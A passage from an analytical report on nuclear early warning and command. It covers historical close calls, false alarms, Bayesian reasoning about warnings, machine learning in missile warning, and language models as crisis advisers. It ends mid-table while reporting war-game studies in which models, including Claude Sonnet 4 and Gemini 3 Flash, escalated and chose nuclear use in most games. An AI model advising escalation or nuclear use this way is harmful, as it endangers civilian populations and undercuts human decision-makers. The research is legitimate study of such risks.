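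*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, published by the National Security Archive, is the best-known account. Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board, compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while someone hits it with a sledgehammer. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had been unable to reach the General Staff, and after an explosion that seemed stronger than the rest, he lost his temper. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to get it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Savitsky then talked to Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface instead.

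Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in an interview described by the National Security Archive (2022) that the danger came later, after B-59 had surfaced. By his account, American aircraft and ships frightened Savitsky into ordering an urgent dive and telling the crew to prepare the torpedo. Savitsky could not get down the ladder because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking it. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and called Savitsky back. In this version the order never reached the torpedo officer.

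The historian Serhii Plokhy also describes the blocked hatch. According to *Nuclear Folly*, The American Scholar's review of his book on the crisis, he thinks there were two scares, one underwater and one on the surface. That would reconcile Orlov's account with Ketov's, but Plokhy may have mistaken two versions of a single event for two events.

Arkhipov might have settled the matter, but he did not want to. In a 1997 talk, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he complained that a newspaper article about the torpedo was part of a campaign against the Soviet armed forces. He never mentioned an order to prepare the torpedo, or his own part in stopping one. He described how an aircraft's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge just before it fired its guns. He said the captain could have dived at once, and nobody would have asked whether the aircraft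 had been shooting at the submarine or past it. Once the men could see again, they realised it was firing past them.

*Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) urges caution about all these memories. The accounts available to Drent came out about 40 years after the events, and the Russian version of what happened inside B-59 relied on Orlov alone. Drent rejects the story that US Tracker aircraft fired machine guns near the submarine, because Trackers carried none. Arkhipov also counted four aircraft of another type, however, so this objection may not refute his version. Peace News reports that Plokhy has since found that B-59's navigator and the officer in charge of its torpedo launchers both remembered an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But neither of them saw what happened on the conning tower.

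It is also uncertain whether Savitsky had permission to fire. One of Drent's two main sources, the Russian journalist Aleksandr Mozgovoi, says that only a special order from the defence minister could release the nuclear torpedoes, in which case firing without one would have been disobedience. The National Security Archive (2012) describes spoken instructions that let captains use them if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Under those instructions, Savitsky did not yet have authority to fire because B-59 had not been holed, though a frightened captain in the dark could easily have believed it had.

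Accounts also differ on whether the Soviet submarine commanders had been warned about the American signals. The United States had told the Soviet government that its ships would use small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. Drent writes that Moscow passed this message on and that B-59's captain had received it, but the Archive found that the Soviet commanders denied ever getting it.

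Savitsky probably ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but it is less clear whether he called for its launch. The National Security Archive concludes that he did, based on the accounts of Orlov, Ketov and two of B-59's officers. However, Orlov's published recollection and the Archive's own summary of Ketov's interview describe only an order to get it ready. In the popular story, the officers held a formal vote, with two in favour of firing and Arkhipov alone against. Krepon (2010) repeated this story with a warning about the reliability of old memories, but Orlov described only a conversation. The claim that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" comes from Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, who said it at a conference in Havana in 2002, as the Lawrence Journal-World reported.

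Other people and some luck may have helped too. In Plokhy's account, the jammed hatch gave the officers time to see a message of apology from the US destroyer *Cony*. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* treats Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old ensign on the *Cony*, as the new hero of the story. Plokhy credits "dumb luck", according to Big Issue. Luck alone does not seem enough, because a delay helps only if someone uses it to look again, as Arkhipov did. His judgement seems to have depended on both the delay and the Americans' signal.

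### Leonard Perroots and Able Archer 83

About six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. During the exercise, US intelligence noticed that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on higher alert. General Billy Minter, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, asked his intelligence chief, Leonard Perroots, whether American forces should do the same. Perroots advised him to keep watching but not to raise the alert, because there was too little evidence to justify it. Minter made the decision on that advice, although writers often credit it to Perroots.

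The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board investigated the episode in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the government declassified in 2015. The board concluded that the officers had acted "correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might fear a surprise attack, or that an American alert might look like the start of one.

Perroots was less sure that he had been right. In January 1989, shortly before he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he wrote a letter complaining that US intelligence agencies had not taken the matter seriously enough. State Department historians published it in 2021. He had learned after the exercise that the Soviet alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and he wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had known this at the time.

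Historians still argue about how dangerous Able Archer was. The board took the Soviet fear seriously, but Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet leaders did not think an attack was coming. If he is right, an American alert would probably have caused some extra tension and little else. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that judgement prevented a war. Perroots's caution was sensible on either view, because raising the alert would have gained little and risked the cycle of alarming precautions that Posen described.

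### The case for discretion

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends this kind of discretion in *Salvific User Error*, published in the April–May 2026 issue of the international security journal *Survival*. The title refers to departures from procedure that look like an operator's mistake but save people from a mistaken procedure.

According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, Orlando draws on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, two of the founders of nuclear strategy, to argue that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which involve people. Warning systems sometimes fail in ways nobody expected. A person who feels doubt or fear may then stop and check, whereas a machine may carry on because it does not detect that the situation is new. Orlando would therefore accept AI for analysing data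 and making systems more reliable, but not for deciding whether to launch.

Petrov fits this argument better than another of Orlando's examples does. On 5 October 1960, a new radar station in Greenland picked up signals that had bounced off the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The station corrected the report before NORAD told the president. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, is also said to have asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. Neither the correction nor the question required anyone to break a rule. The episode supports having time to check and someone who asks a good question, which a well-designed procedure could also provide.

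Orlando's praise of human fear also needs qualifying. Fear may have helped Petrov to hesitate, but on B-59 it seems to have pushed Savitsky towards firing the torpedo. Doubt seems more useful than fear, because a person who doubts a warning has a reason to look for more evidence, while a frightened person may want to act before it is too late.

He also doubts that governments could guarantee a ban on AI launch decisions, and he thinks this uncertainty might strengthen deterrence, because an attacker who suspects that retaliation is automatic has less hope of escaping it. This can be reconciled with his defence of hesitation if an attacker expects no hesitation while the people in charge still hesitate in practice, which is a version of the always/never dilemma. That combination would be difficult to maintain for decades.

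### How much three good endings can prove

These officers are famous because their crises ended peacefully. If a captain in B-59's position had fired and a nuclear war had followed, few people would now be writing about the value of discretion. Writers who study only crises that ended peacefully will find that judgement worked every time, however often it actually fails.

Three good outcomes would be weak evidence even if the cases had been chosen at random, and they are weaker still because writers chose these cases for their endings. Suppose the cases were random and independent, and let *p* be the probability that a commander in such a situation makes a disastrous choice. The probability that all three cases end well is then (1 − *p*)³. This is about 73 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent, and 12.5 per cent if *p* is 50 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent only when *p* reaches about 63 per cent,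 so three successes are compatible with commanders who make disastrous choices more than half the time.

None of the close calls, including the less famous ones, led to nuclear war, which is some evidence that commanders judge well. If they had faced hundreds of such choices and failed half the time, avoiding war would have taken either enormous luck or very good safeguards elsewhere. But nobody knows how many such choices there were. A bad decision might also have stopped short of war because a superior did not believe the commander's report or a torpedo failed to work.

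The usual examples of officers credited with preventing nuclear war leave out those who followed their procedures and were right to do so. When NORAD had serious computer false alarms in 1979 and 1980, its staff checked the warnings against other sensors, as they were supposed to. Showing that departing from the rules is safer than following them would require comparing officers who did each, but the known cases are too few and too different for that.

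The cases can show only that a warning system can be wrong even when it reports high confidence, that a procedure can leave out the fact that matters, and that a person on the spot can sometimes notice. Petrov's case is enough to prove that this is possible, even if his superiors would have caught the error themselves.

### Discretion that adds to the danger

Commanders who are free to use their judgement to ignore a false warning may also use it to believe one. On B-59, Savitsky was using his judgement too, although the incident is often told as the story of Arkhipov's good judgement. Savitsky had no contact with headquarters, heard explosions against the hull, and concluded that a war might have begun. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, found that conditions like these might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear torpedoes more than once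 during the crisis.

American presidents deliberately accepted a similar risk. On 22 May 1957 President Eisenhower approved an authorisation to use nuclear weapons without a fresh presidential order, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive. By the end of 1959 the Pentagon had turned it into instructions for a few senior commanders. They could order nuclear retaliation if an attack was under way and there was clearly no time for the president or his successor to decide. Eisenhower approved this even though he worried that someone further down the chain of command might do something foolish.

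On 30 January 1961, ten days after Kennedy took office, his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in a memorandum that a commander facing a substantial Soviet military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. This would have been a legal use of delegated authority. Within the limits of his instructions, the commander would have had to judge for himself whether the attack was big enough, whether he had tried hard enough to reach Washington, and whether the silence meant that the president was dead or that a telephone cable had broken.

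Advance instructions can also leave too little to judgement. Notes from a meeting President Johnson held in October 1968 describe standing orders for an attack that killed the president or left him out of reach. The orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was small or accidental. Johnson's advisers persuaded him to allow a limited response against either country alone, and to rule out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Until then, for about a decade, commanders had wide discretion to decide when the authority applied but very little choice in how to use it.

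A commander can raise the danger without coming near a launch, as General Thomas Power did in October 1962. He led Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US long-range bombers and land-based missiles. On 24 October the command moved on Washington's orders to DEFCON 2, the alert level just below readiness for imminent war. Power then spoke to his commanders around the world over an uncoded radio link, which Soviet listeners could hear. According to the text in Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, he said that the country was in a serious situation and that his forces were well prepared. He asked everyone to use "calm judgment" and told them to contact headquarters if they were unsure what to do and had time.

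The words were mostly reassuring, and Power did not disobey an order by saying them. But he had not cleared the broadcast with the civilian leaders, who were trying to control every signal that Moscow received. Someone who thought Soviet leaders needed frightening might call it a good decision, while someone who feared they were already looking for signs of an attack would call it reckless. There is no good evidence that the message changed what Soviet leaders did, so it is an example of a risk rather than a near-disaster. Discretion lets officers act on their own view of how to handle an opponent, which may differ from the president's.

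### Training, rank and independent information

A government cannot plan on having a particular person on duty. Petrov later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought his colleagues would have reported the alarm as an attack. Arkhipov was on B-59 because the brigade had distributed its staff officers among the four submarines. With other officers in their places, both incidents might have ended differently.

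Governments can, however, plan for some of the conditions that made good judgement easier, such as training. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that Petrov could overrule his console because he understood how the satellites worked and how they might fail. This suggests teaching operators about the weaknesses of their equipment and giving them practice with false warnings, to help them avoid automation bias. Nazir and Imtiaz also discuss a proposal for "default-to-delay" systems, in which an unusual reading automatically slows the process down. Such a system would depend less on an operator's temperament, but its designers would still have to decide what counts as unusual, and an enemy that knew the criteria might try to trigger the delay.

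Rank seems to have mattered on B-59. Arkhipov and Savitsky held the same rank, although some accounts make Arkhipov the superior. Arkhipov was also the brigade's chief of staff, and Drent describes the two men as sharing command. Savitsky could therefore listen to him without consulting a subordinate, and Arkhipov could object without defying his captain. Perroots was junior to Minter, but Minter had asked for his opinion. In both cases the person with doubts had a recognised right to express them. A second officer who is present only to turn a key is a much weaker safeguard of this kind.

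Independent information helped most when it answered a simple factual question. Arkhipov could see that the Americans were signalling, and Petrov's superiors could have waited to see whether missiles appeared on radar. Savitsky had much less information. He had no link to Moscow, and Arkhipov recalled that the submarines had followed the crisis mainly through scraps of American public radio.

Perroots's letter shows that more information does not always make people more cautious. Accurate, well-sourced information he learned later made him less confident in the advice that had kept the situation calm. Evidence that an opponent is preparing nuclear weapons does not show whether the opponent is about to attack or fears being attacked. To tell the difference, Perroots would have needed to know how Moscow saw the exercise, and US intelligence agencies were still arguing about that when he retired.

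## Machine learning in early warning and the problem of false alarms

The simplest argument for using machine learning in early warning is that it could prevent classification errors like the one behind Petrov's alarm, when Soviet computers registered sunlight on clouds as five missile launches. Software that could tell the two apart would have spared him his decision. The argument is a good one for errors of this kind, but in three of the four other best-known false alarms, the sensors were working properly and something else caused the alarm.

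### How satellites and radars confirm a launch

A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. During that time, an infrared satellite about 36,000 km up can detect the hot exhaust against the Earth. Computers on the ground join successive detections into a track, which shows where the hot spot is heading, and estimate what kind of missile it is. Once the engines stop, the satellite can usually no longer detect the missile.

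A radar sends out radio pulses and measures how long the echoes take to return. An echo that arrives after a hundredth of a second came from an object about 1,500 km away. Radar can follow a warhead long after the engines have stopped, and it gives a better estimate than satellites do of where the warhead will land. But the horizon at first hides a missile launched deep inside Russia, so radar confirmation comes several minutes after the satellite report.

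The US requires both kinds of sensor to confirm a warning, a rule officials call dual phenomenology. It works because what causes a false alarm in one kind rarely causes one in the other. Reflected sunlight can look like hot exhaust to an infrared detector, but it gives a radar nothing to track. The moon returns a radar echo, but it doesn't look like a rocket engine to an infrared detector.

People also check the sensors directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Cold War routine in which NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world as soon as a launch report arrived, while the Pentagon opened a conference with the other command posts. Staff followed this routine for foreign missile launches in general, so they practiced it often.

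Two sensors can confirm that a rocket is in the air, but they can't show why someone launched it. Their agreement is also much weaker evidence if the same faulty computer processed both reports.

### Four false alarms

The alarm at Thule in Greenland in October 1960 is the only one of the four in which a sensor's own readings were misleading. The radar's pulses had travelled to the rising moon and back, which takes about 2.5 seconds. An echo from a missile would return within a few hundredths of a second, so the equipment probably matched each lunar echo to a later pulse and calculated a much shorter distance. How long the alarm lasted is poorly documented. The United States had no warning satellites to compare with the radar, so Slemon's question about Khrushchev's whereabouts partly served as the check that a satellite would provide today.

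On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command centre showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines alone. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had loaded a training tape into a live computer by mistake. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

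Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memorandum filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House aide's covering note. Within about a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the bomber command had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real attack. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. Officials on an emergency call judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The National Security Archive gives eight minutes, possibly because it counts to a later step.

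By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists also describes bomber crews boarding their aircraft, whereas Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated. Both accounts could be true if Brown didn't count aircraft as activated when their crews boarded but stayed on the ground.

Brown found the episode reassuring overall. He praised "a system design that places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes", and told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Seven months later, a different fault produced another false warning of an attack.

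On 3 June 1980 a component failed in one of NORAD's communications computers. The General Accounting Office told a congressional committee in 1985 that it was a 46-cent chip. To test its lines, the computer constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so command posts received figures that kept changing and did not match each other. NORAD's sensors had detected no attack, and staff rejected the warning within minutes.

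The chip failed again on 6 June, during testing. According to a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the computers generated almost the same information as before and some bomber crews started their engines. Brown was no longer reassured, and after three incidents in May and June he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive. GAO later put the cost of the fixes, including better test procedures and facilities, at more than $16 million.

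Real objects in the sky caused less famous alarms in the same months. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists an alarm from October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch from a submarine. This may be the alarm in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, in which Odom heard of a launch off Oregon and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included a missile whose early path could have led to the United States. GAO's auditors thought that NORAD could have prevented the computer failures of 1979 and 1980, but that no one could build a system to cover every exception.

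The Norwegian case of 25 January 1995 also began with a real rocket, which scientists launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from a US submarine. An attack could have started with a single missile, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might have blinded the radars before the main strike. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After several minutes of tracking, officers could tell that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

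Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. It is uncertain how close the incident came to a Russian launch, and Yeltsin had political reasons to look in command. Satellite data would not have helped much, since it would only have confirmed that someone had launched a rocket, and the crews needed Norway's letter to know that it was not an attack.

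### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on only one occasion in 1,000 when there is no attack. It would be natural to think that an alarm from this sensor is almost certainly real, but that depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two. Let *p* be the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and *f* the chance of an alarm if there is none. The chance of an attack after an alarm is then:

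*dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

If the chance of an attack at a quiet moment is one in a million, a billion such moments would include 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them, but it would also give about a million false alarms. Only 990 of roughly 1,001,000 alarms, or about 0.1 per cent, would be real.

These numbers are only for illustration, but small changes to the example show what matters most:

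| Chance of attack beforehand | What the sensors report | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | One alarm | About 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | Alarms from two independent sensors | About 50% |
| 1 in a million | Two alarms, with shared software that repeats an error half the time | About 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | One alarm, while an independent sensor detects nothing | About 0.001% |
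| 1 in 100 | One alarm | About 91% |
| 1 in 100 | One alarm, while an independent sensor detects nothing | About 9% |

A second sensor provides much stronger confirmation if its errors are independent of the first's. If a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm one time in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will do so together one time in a million. If the same software processes both reports, and the radar repeats half of the satellite's false alarms, both will be wrong together about one time in 2,000. The radar alarm then only doubles the probability that an attack is under way, from about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, although a president may take it as full confirmation.

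The chance of an attack before any warning, called the prior, matters as much. Raising the sensor's detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change the 0.1 per cent in the table, and cutting its false alarms tenfold would raise the figure to about 1 per cent. Raising the prior from one in a million to one in 100 would raise the figure to 91 per cent with the same sensor. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks low tension helped officers doubt the 1979 warning, which came from a training tape. The same false warning would have been more believable during a confrontation.

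Bayes' rule cannot give a leader a trustworthy number in a crisis, because nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack. Two sensible officers' estimates might differ by a factor of 1,000, and might depend on alerts that each side had ordered out of fear of the other. The rule still helps to identify the most dangerous errors and to distinguish a confidence figure on a screen from the chance of an attack. Even if a leader knew that the chance of an attack was 91 per cent, retaliating would carry about a one in 11 chance of starting the war by mistake.

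### What the United States has built and plans to build

The machine-learning projects closest to missile warning address different problems. NORAD wanted Pathfinder to find objects that operators had been missing. In 2015 a man flew a gyrocopter, a tiny open aircraft, into central Washington, and none of the separate systems watching the area gave operators the full picture. NORAD later ran that day's data through Pathfinder and easily found the gyrocopter, according to Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to* (2021).

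The demonstration was reasonable, but it was a weak test because the developers knew what they were looking for. It doesn't show how many birds or balloons the software would report on an ordinary day. An aircraft over Washington is also a very different target from a missile warhead in space.

Pathfinder takes in radar data before other processing has discarded much of it. Janes' *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* describes a program that combines raw radar data and applies machine learning to the result, and Air & Space Forces Magazine lists live radar feeds and civilian air traffic data among the prototype's inputs. US Central Command has reused Pathfinder's algorithms to find drones in the Middle East. Its deputy commander said in Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification* that the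 algorithms search radar returns normally thrown away as clutter. This can reveal targets that people would have missed, but it can also produce more false alarms.

Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, developed for the infrared satellites that detect missile launches, is much closer to nuclear warning. A false track is a set of detections that the processing software has joined into the path of a missile that does not exist. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That implies only five or six real events a month, most of them presumably tests or launches in distant wars. Operators dismiss nearly all the false alarms as routine, which makes them far less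 serious than those of 1979 and 1980.

The software compares features such as speed and altitude with those of known missiles. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could have removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. At that rate operators would still have about 240 false tracks for each real one.

Accounts differ on what happens to a track the software judges to be false. Sodders says operators see fewer false events. But John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman executive, told C4ISRNET that the software would still show a doubtful object to the operator, who would decide. The difference matters because an operator can correct a wrong label only if the track reaches the screen. The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by early 2025, but it is unclear from public accounts whether it did.

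The newest effort is still at the proposal stage. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which adapts commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for software that combines satellite images, radar data, live video and classified intelligence reports on space and missile threats. In the call, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU asks for results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. The software should attach a confidence score to each alert and support anything from review by an analyst to fully automated workflows.

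The DIU does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project mainly as help for missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The project is not evidence that the Pentagon is automating nuclear decisions. However, its data overlap with those used for nuclear warning, and a program built for missile defence could later inform nuclear warning.

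The Space Force has also retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites, part of the series that detected no launches during the 1979 alarm, and is launching a large network of smaller satellites, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, in The Straits Times, describes an internal report that warned of a high probability that serious defects would be discovered only in orbit. The satellites' developers say they are addressing the problems.

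### What machine learning could improve

Fewer false tracks would help operators. Stengel pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so without better software each improvement in the satellites adds to the operators' work. A crew that has dismissed 1,000 false tracks in a month might dismiss a real one out of habit. It might also have less time to examine an unusual case like Petrov's.

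Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds two other uses. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. The second use seems more promising, partly because so much data exists on equipment working normally. It might also have helped in June 1980, when the reported number of missiles fluctuated in a way that no attack would produce. However, an ordinary rule that checked the messages for consistency could also have caught the error. GAO lists error checking of outgoing messages among the fixes NORAD made.

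Software could also save time. The DIU's director in 2021, Mike Brown, told Air Force Times that operators had about 12 minutes to decide whether an attack was coming over North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had cut minutes from the process. He was describing his own organisation's product and gave no measurements, but the claim is believable because staff had previously passed much of the data by telephone. The value of those minutes depends on whether people use them to check the warning or are expected to decide sooner.

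In 1979, officers took about a minute to notice that the display contradicted the sensors, and several more to reach a formal judgement. A program that constantly compared the display with each sensor's own data could point out such a contradiction in seconds. It could give people reasons to doubt an alarm without helping to produce it.

### What it could make worse

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so developers have to train software on missile tests, launches in other wars and simulations. The DIU counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data, meaning artificial examples, as an advantage in a proposal. That is sensible when real examples are missing, but the resulting software will be best at recognising attacks that resemble the simulations. The 1979 tape simulated a Soviet attack, and a program trained on similar simulations might well have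 given it a very high score.

Even data that exist may be hard to get. ISS Tracker's *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (2026) quotes Devin Elder of Northrop Grumman, who said some agencies have useful sensors but do not want to share their raw data, perhaps because they are classified.

The trial of the false-track software shows how little a good result can prove about rare events. If its 100,000 tracks had the usual mix, only about 83 of them were real. Even if the software found all 83, it could still miss up to about 3.5 per cent of real missiles, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The developers may have included many more real tracks, but Sodders doesn't give the number. A miss rate of 3.5 per cent would hardly matter in an attack by hundreds of missiles, but it could matter a great deal if someone launched only one.

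Unfamiliar inputs are a related problem. Stengel said that developers have to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios, so the software may handle a new weapon badly until they do. New satellites can cause similar trouble, because a model trained on an older sensor's readings may not work as well on those from its replacement. A classifier can also give a high confidence score to something unlike anything in its training data. According to Mishra and Reiner, planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. This caution seems justified for the warning itself, although rule-based programs have blind spots too, as Petrov's false alarm showed.

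An adversary might also try to deceive the software, either by disguising an attack or by faking one. Armed forces have always tried to fool each other's sensors, but machine-learning software may have weaknesses that its developers do not know about. Tests on past data cannot show how it would cope with an opponent who deliberately avoids the patterns it has learned to detect. A country might also cause a false alarm by accident while trying to hide something else.

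Shared errors are probably the most serious risk, because they can cancel the benefits of better accuracy. In the earlier example of two independent sensors, new software might cut each one's false alarms by 80 per cent, to one in 5,000. If the sensors stayed independent, double false alarms would become 25 times rarer. But if the same software handles both sensors, and half of one sensor's false alarms are repeated by the other, double false alarms become about 100 times more common than before. Two alarms at a quiet moment would then mean about a 1 per cent chance of attack, down from 50 per cent. In this example, the software makes double false alarms rarer only if fewer than about one in 200 of one sensor's errors are repeated by the other.

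The real rate of shared errors is unknown, but some processing is already being consolidated. In September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron, a missile-warning unit at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, accepted the second delivery of FORGE, a new ground system for processing warning-satellite data. Space Operations Command expects FORGE to be central to the ground network for infrared satellites, including older ones. If satellites of different generations use the same processing, one error could affect them all, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. The radars can still provide a separate check as long as their reports do not depend on that software.

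The DIU asks companies to show their software's reasoning and record where its data came from. A good record could reveal that two alerts that seem to confirm each other came from the same faulty source. But an operator would need time to read the record, and might be less likely to do so if they tend to trust the machine's output. In 1979 officers had direct links to the sensors, so they could check what the satellites and radars had detected without relying on NORAD's display. Anyone who uses machine learning to combine warning data would do well to keep those links and let operators see the satellite and radar reports before the software merges them.

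## Language models as advisers in a nuclear crisis

Once officers accept a warning as real, someone has to tell the president how the United States can respond. US Strategic Command wants AI to speed up that work too. Language models are an obvious candidate because much of the work is reading reports and writing options, but it is unclear whether any nuclear command uses them. The evidence about their advice comes from simulated crises, in which models often threatened to use nuclear weapons and gave different answers to the same question. However, the most alarming results were due in large part to the rules of the simulations.

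### What Strategic Command wants from AI

General Cotton said in 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions, but he didn't specify which part of the work he meant. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) describes a think-tank event in November 2024 where he had been more specific. Cotton imagined a president telling him what he wanted done, and said he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours. He also wanted AI to help with intelligence products and tracking the status of his forces. He ruled out anything like the WOPR, the war-planning computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

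Other officers have suggested narrower uses. At a 2025 symposium, Major General Ty Neuman of the Air Force's nuclear command proposed software that would find the fastest and safest route for a launch order. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wanted to predict equipment faults.

It is less clear what Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, wants. He did not mention AI in his spoken opening statement to the Senate in March 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026).

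Some former officials would go further than Cotton. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, says AI could recommend options to a president during a nuclear war. It might identify targets that matter little to the political objective or that other weapons have already destroyed. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, calls a ban on all AI in nuclear command "profoundly wrong". He would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president.

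Software that drafts and ranks a president's options can have a lot of influence over his decision. Suppose it drafts 40 responses to an attack and ranks them, and officers show the president the top three because he has only ten minutes to decide. He can choose any of the three or refuse them all, but he will probably never hear about the other 37. If the software ranks responses by how many enemy missiles they would destroy, waiting for better information will come last, because it destroys none.

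Human staffs also filter options, and General Holloway's staff did so deliberately when Kissinger visited in 1970. But a president can ask a general why an option is missing, and two hours of staff work give several people a chance to object that they would hardly have in two minutes.

Before his confirmation, Correll gave the Senate Armed Services Committee written answers that described what good advice has to cover (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). He said that the relevant factors would depend on the situation but would probably include the president's objectives, force posture, the consequences of using or not using the forces, and the effects on allies. A database can track force posture, but the other factors need political judgement. Any list of options contains some of that judgement, even if the reader doesn't notice it.

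### Payne's simulated crises

Two experiments from 2024 started most of the current debate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China war game with no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

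Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put newer models through longer nuclear crises. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more warheads (1,944 against 347), and the other had a much larger army. A turn went like this:

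1. Each model wrote an assessment of the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal, which announced what it would do, and an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the positions held before the crisis. Another 11 used diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The last ten involved nuclear weapons, from announcing that their use was under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities.

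Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

Each model appears 14 times in the results, because a game against itself counts twice:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Full nuclear war |
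|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1 |
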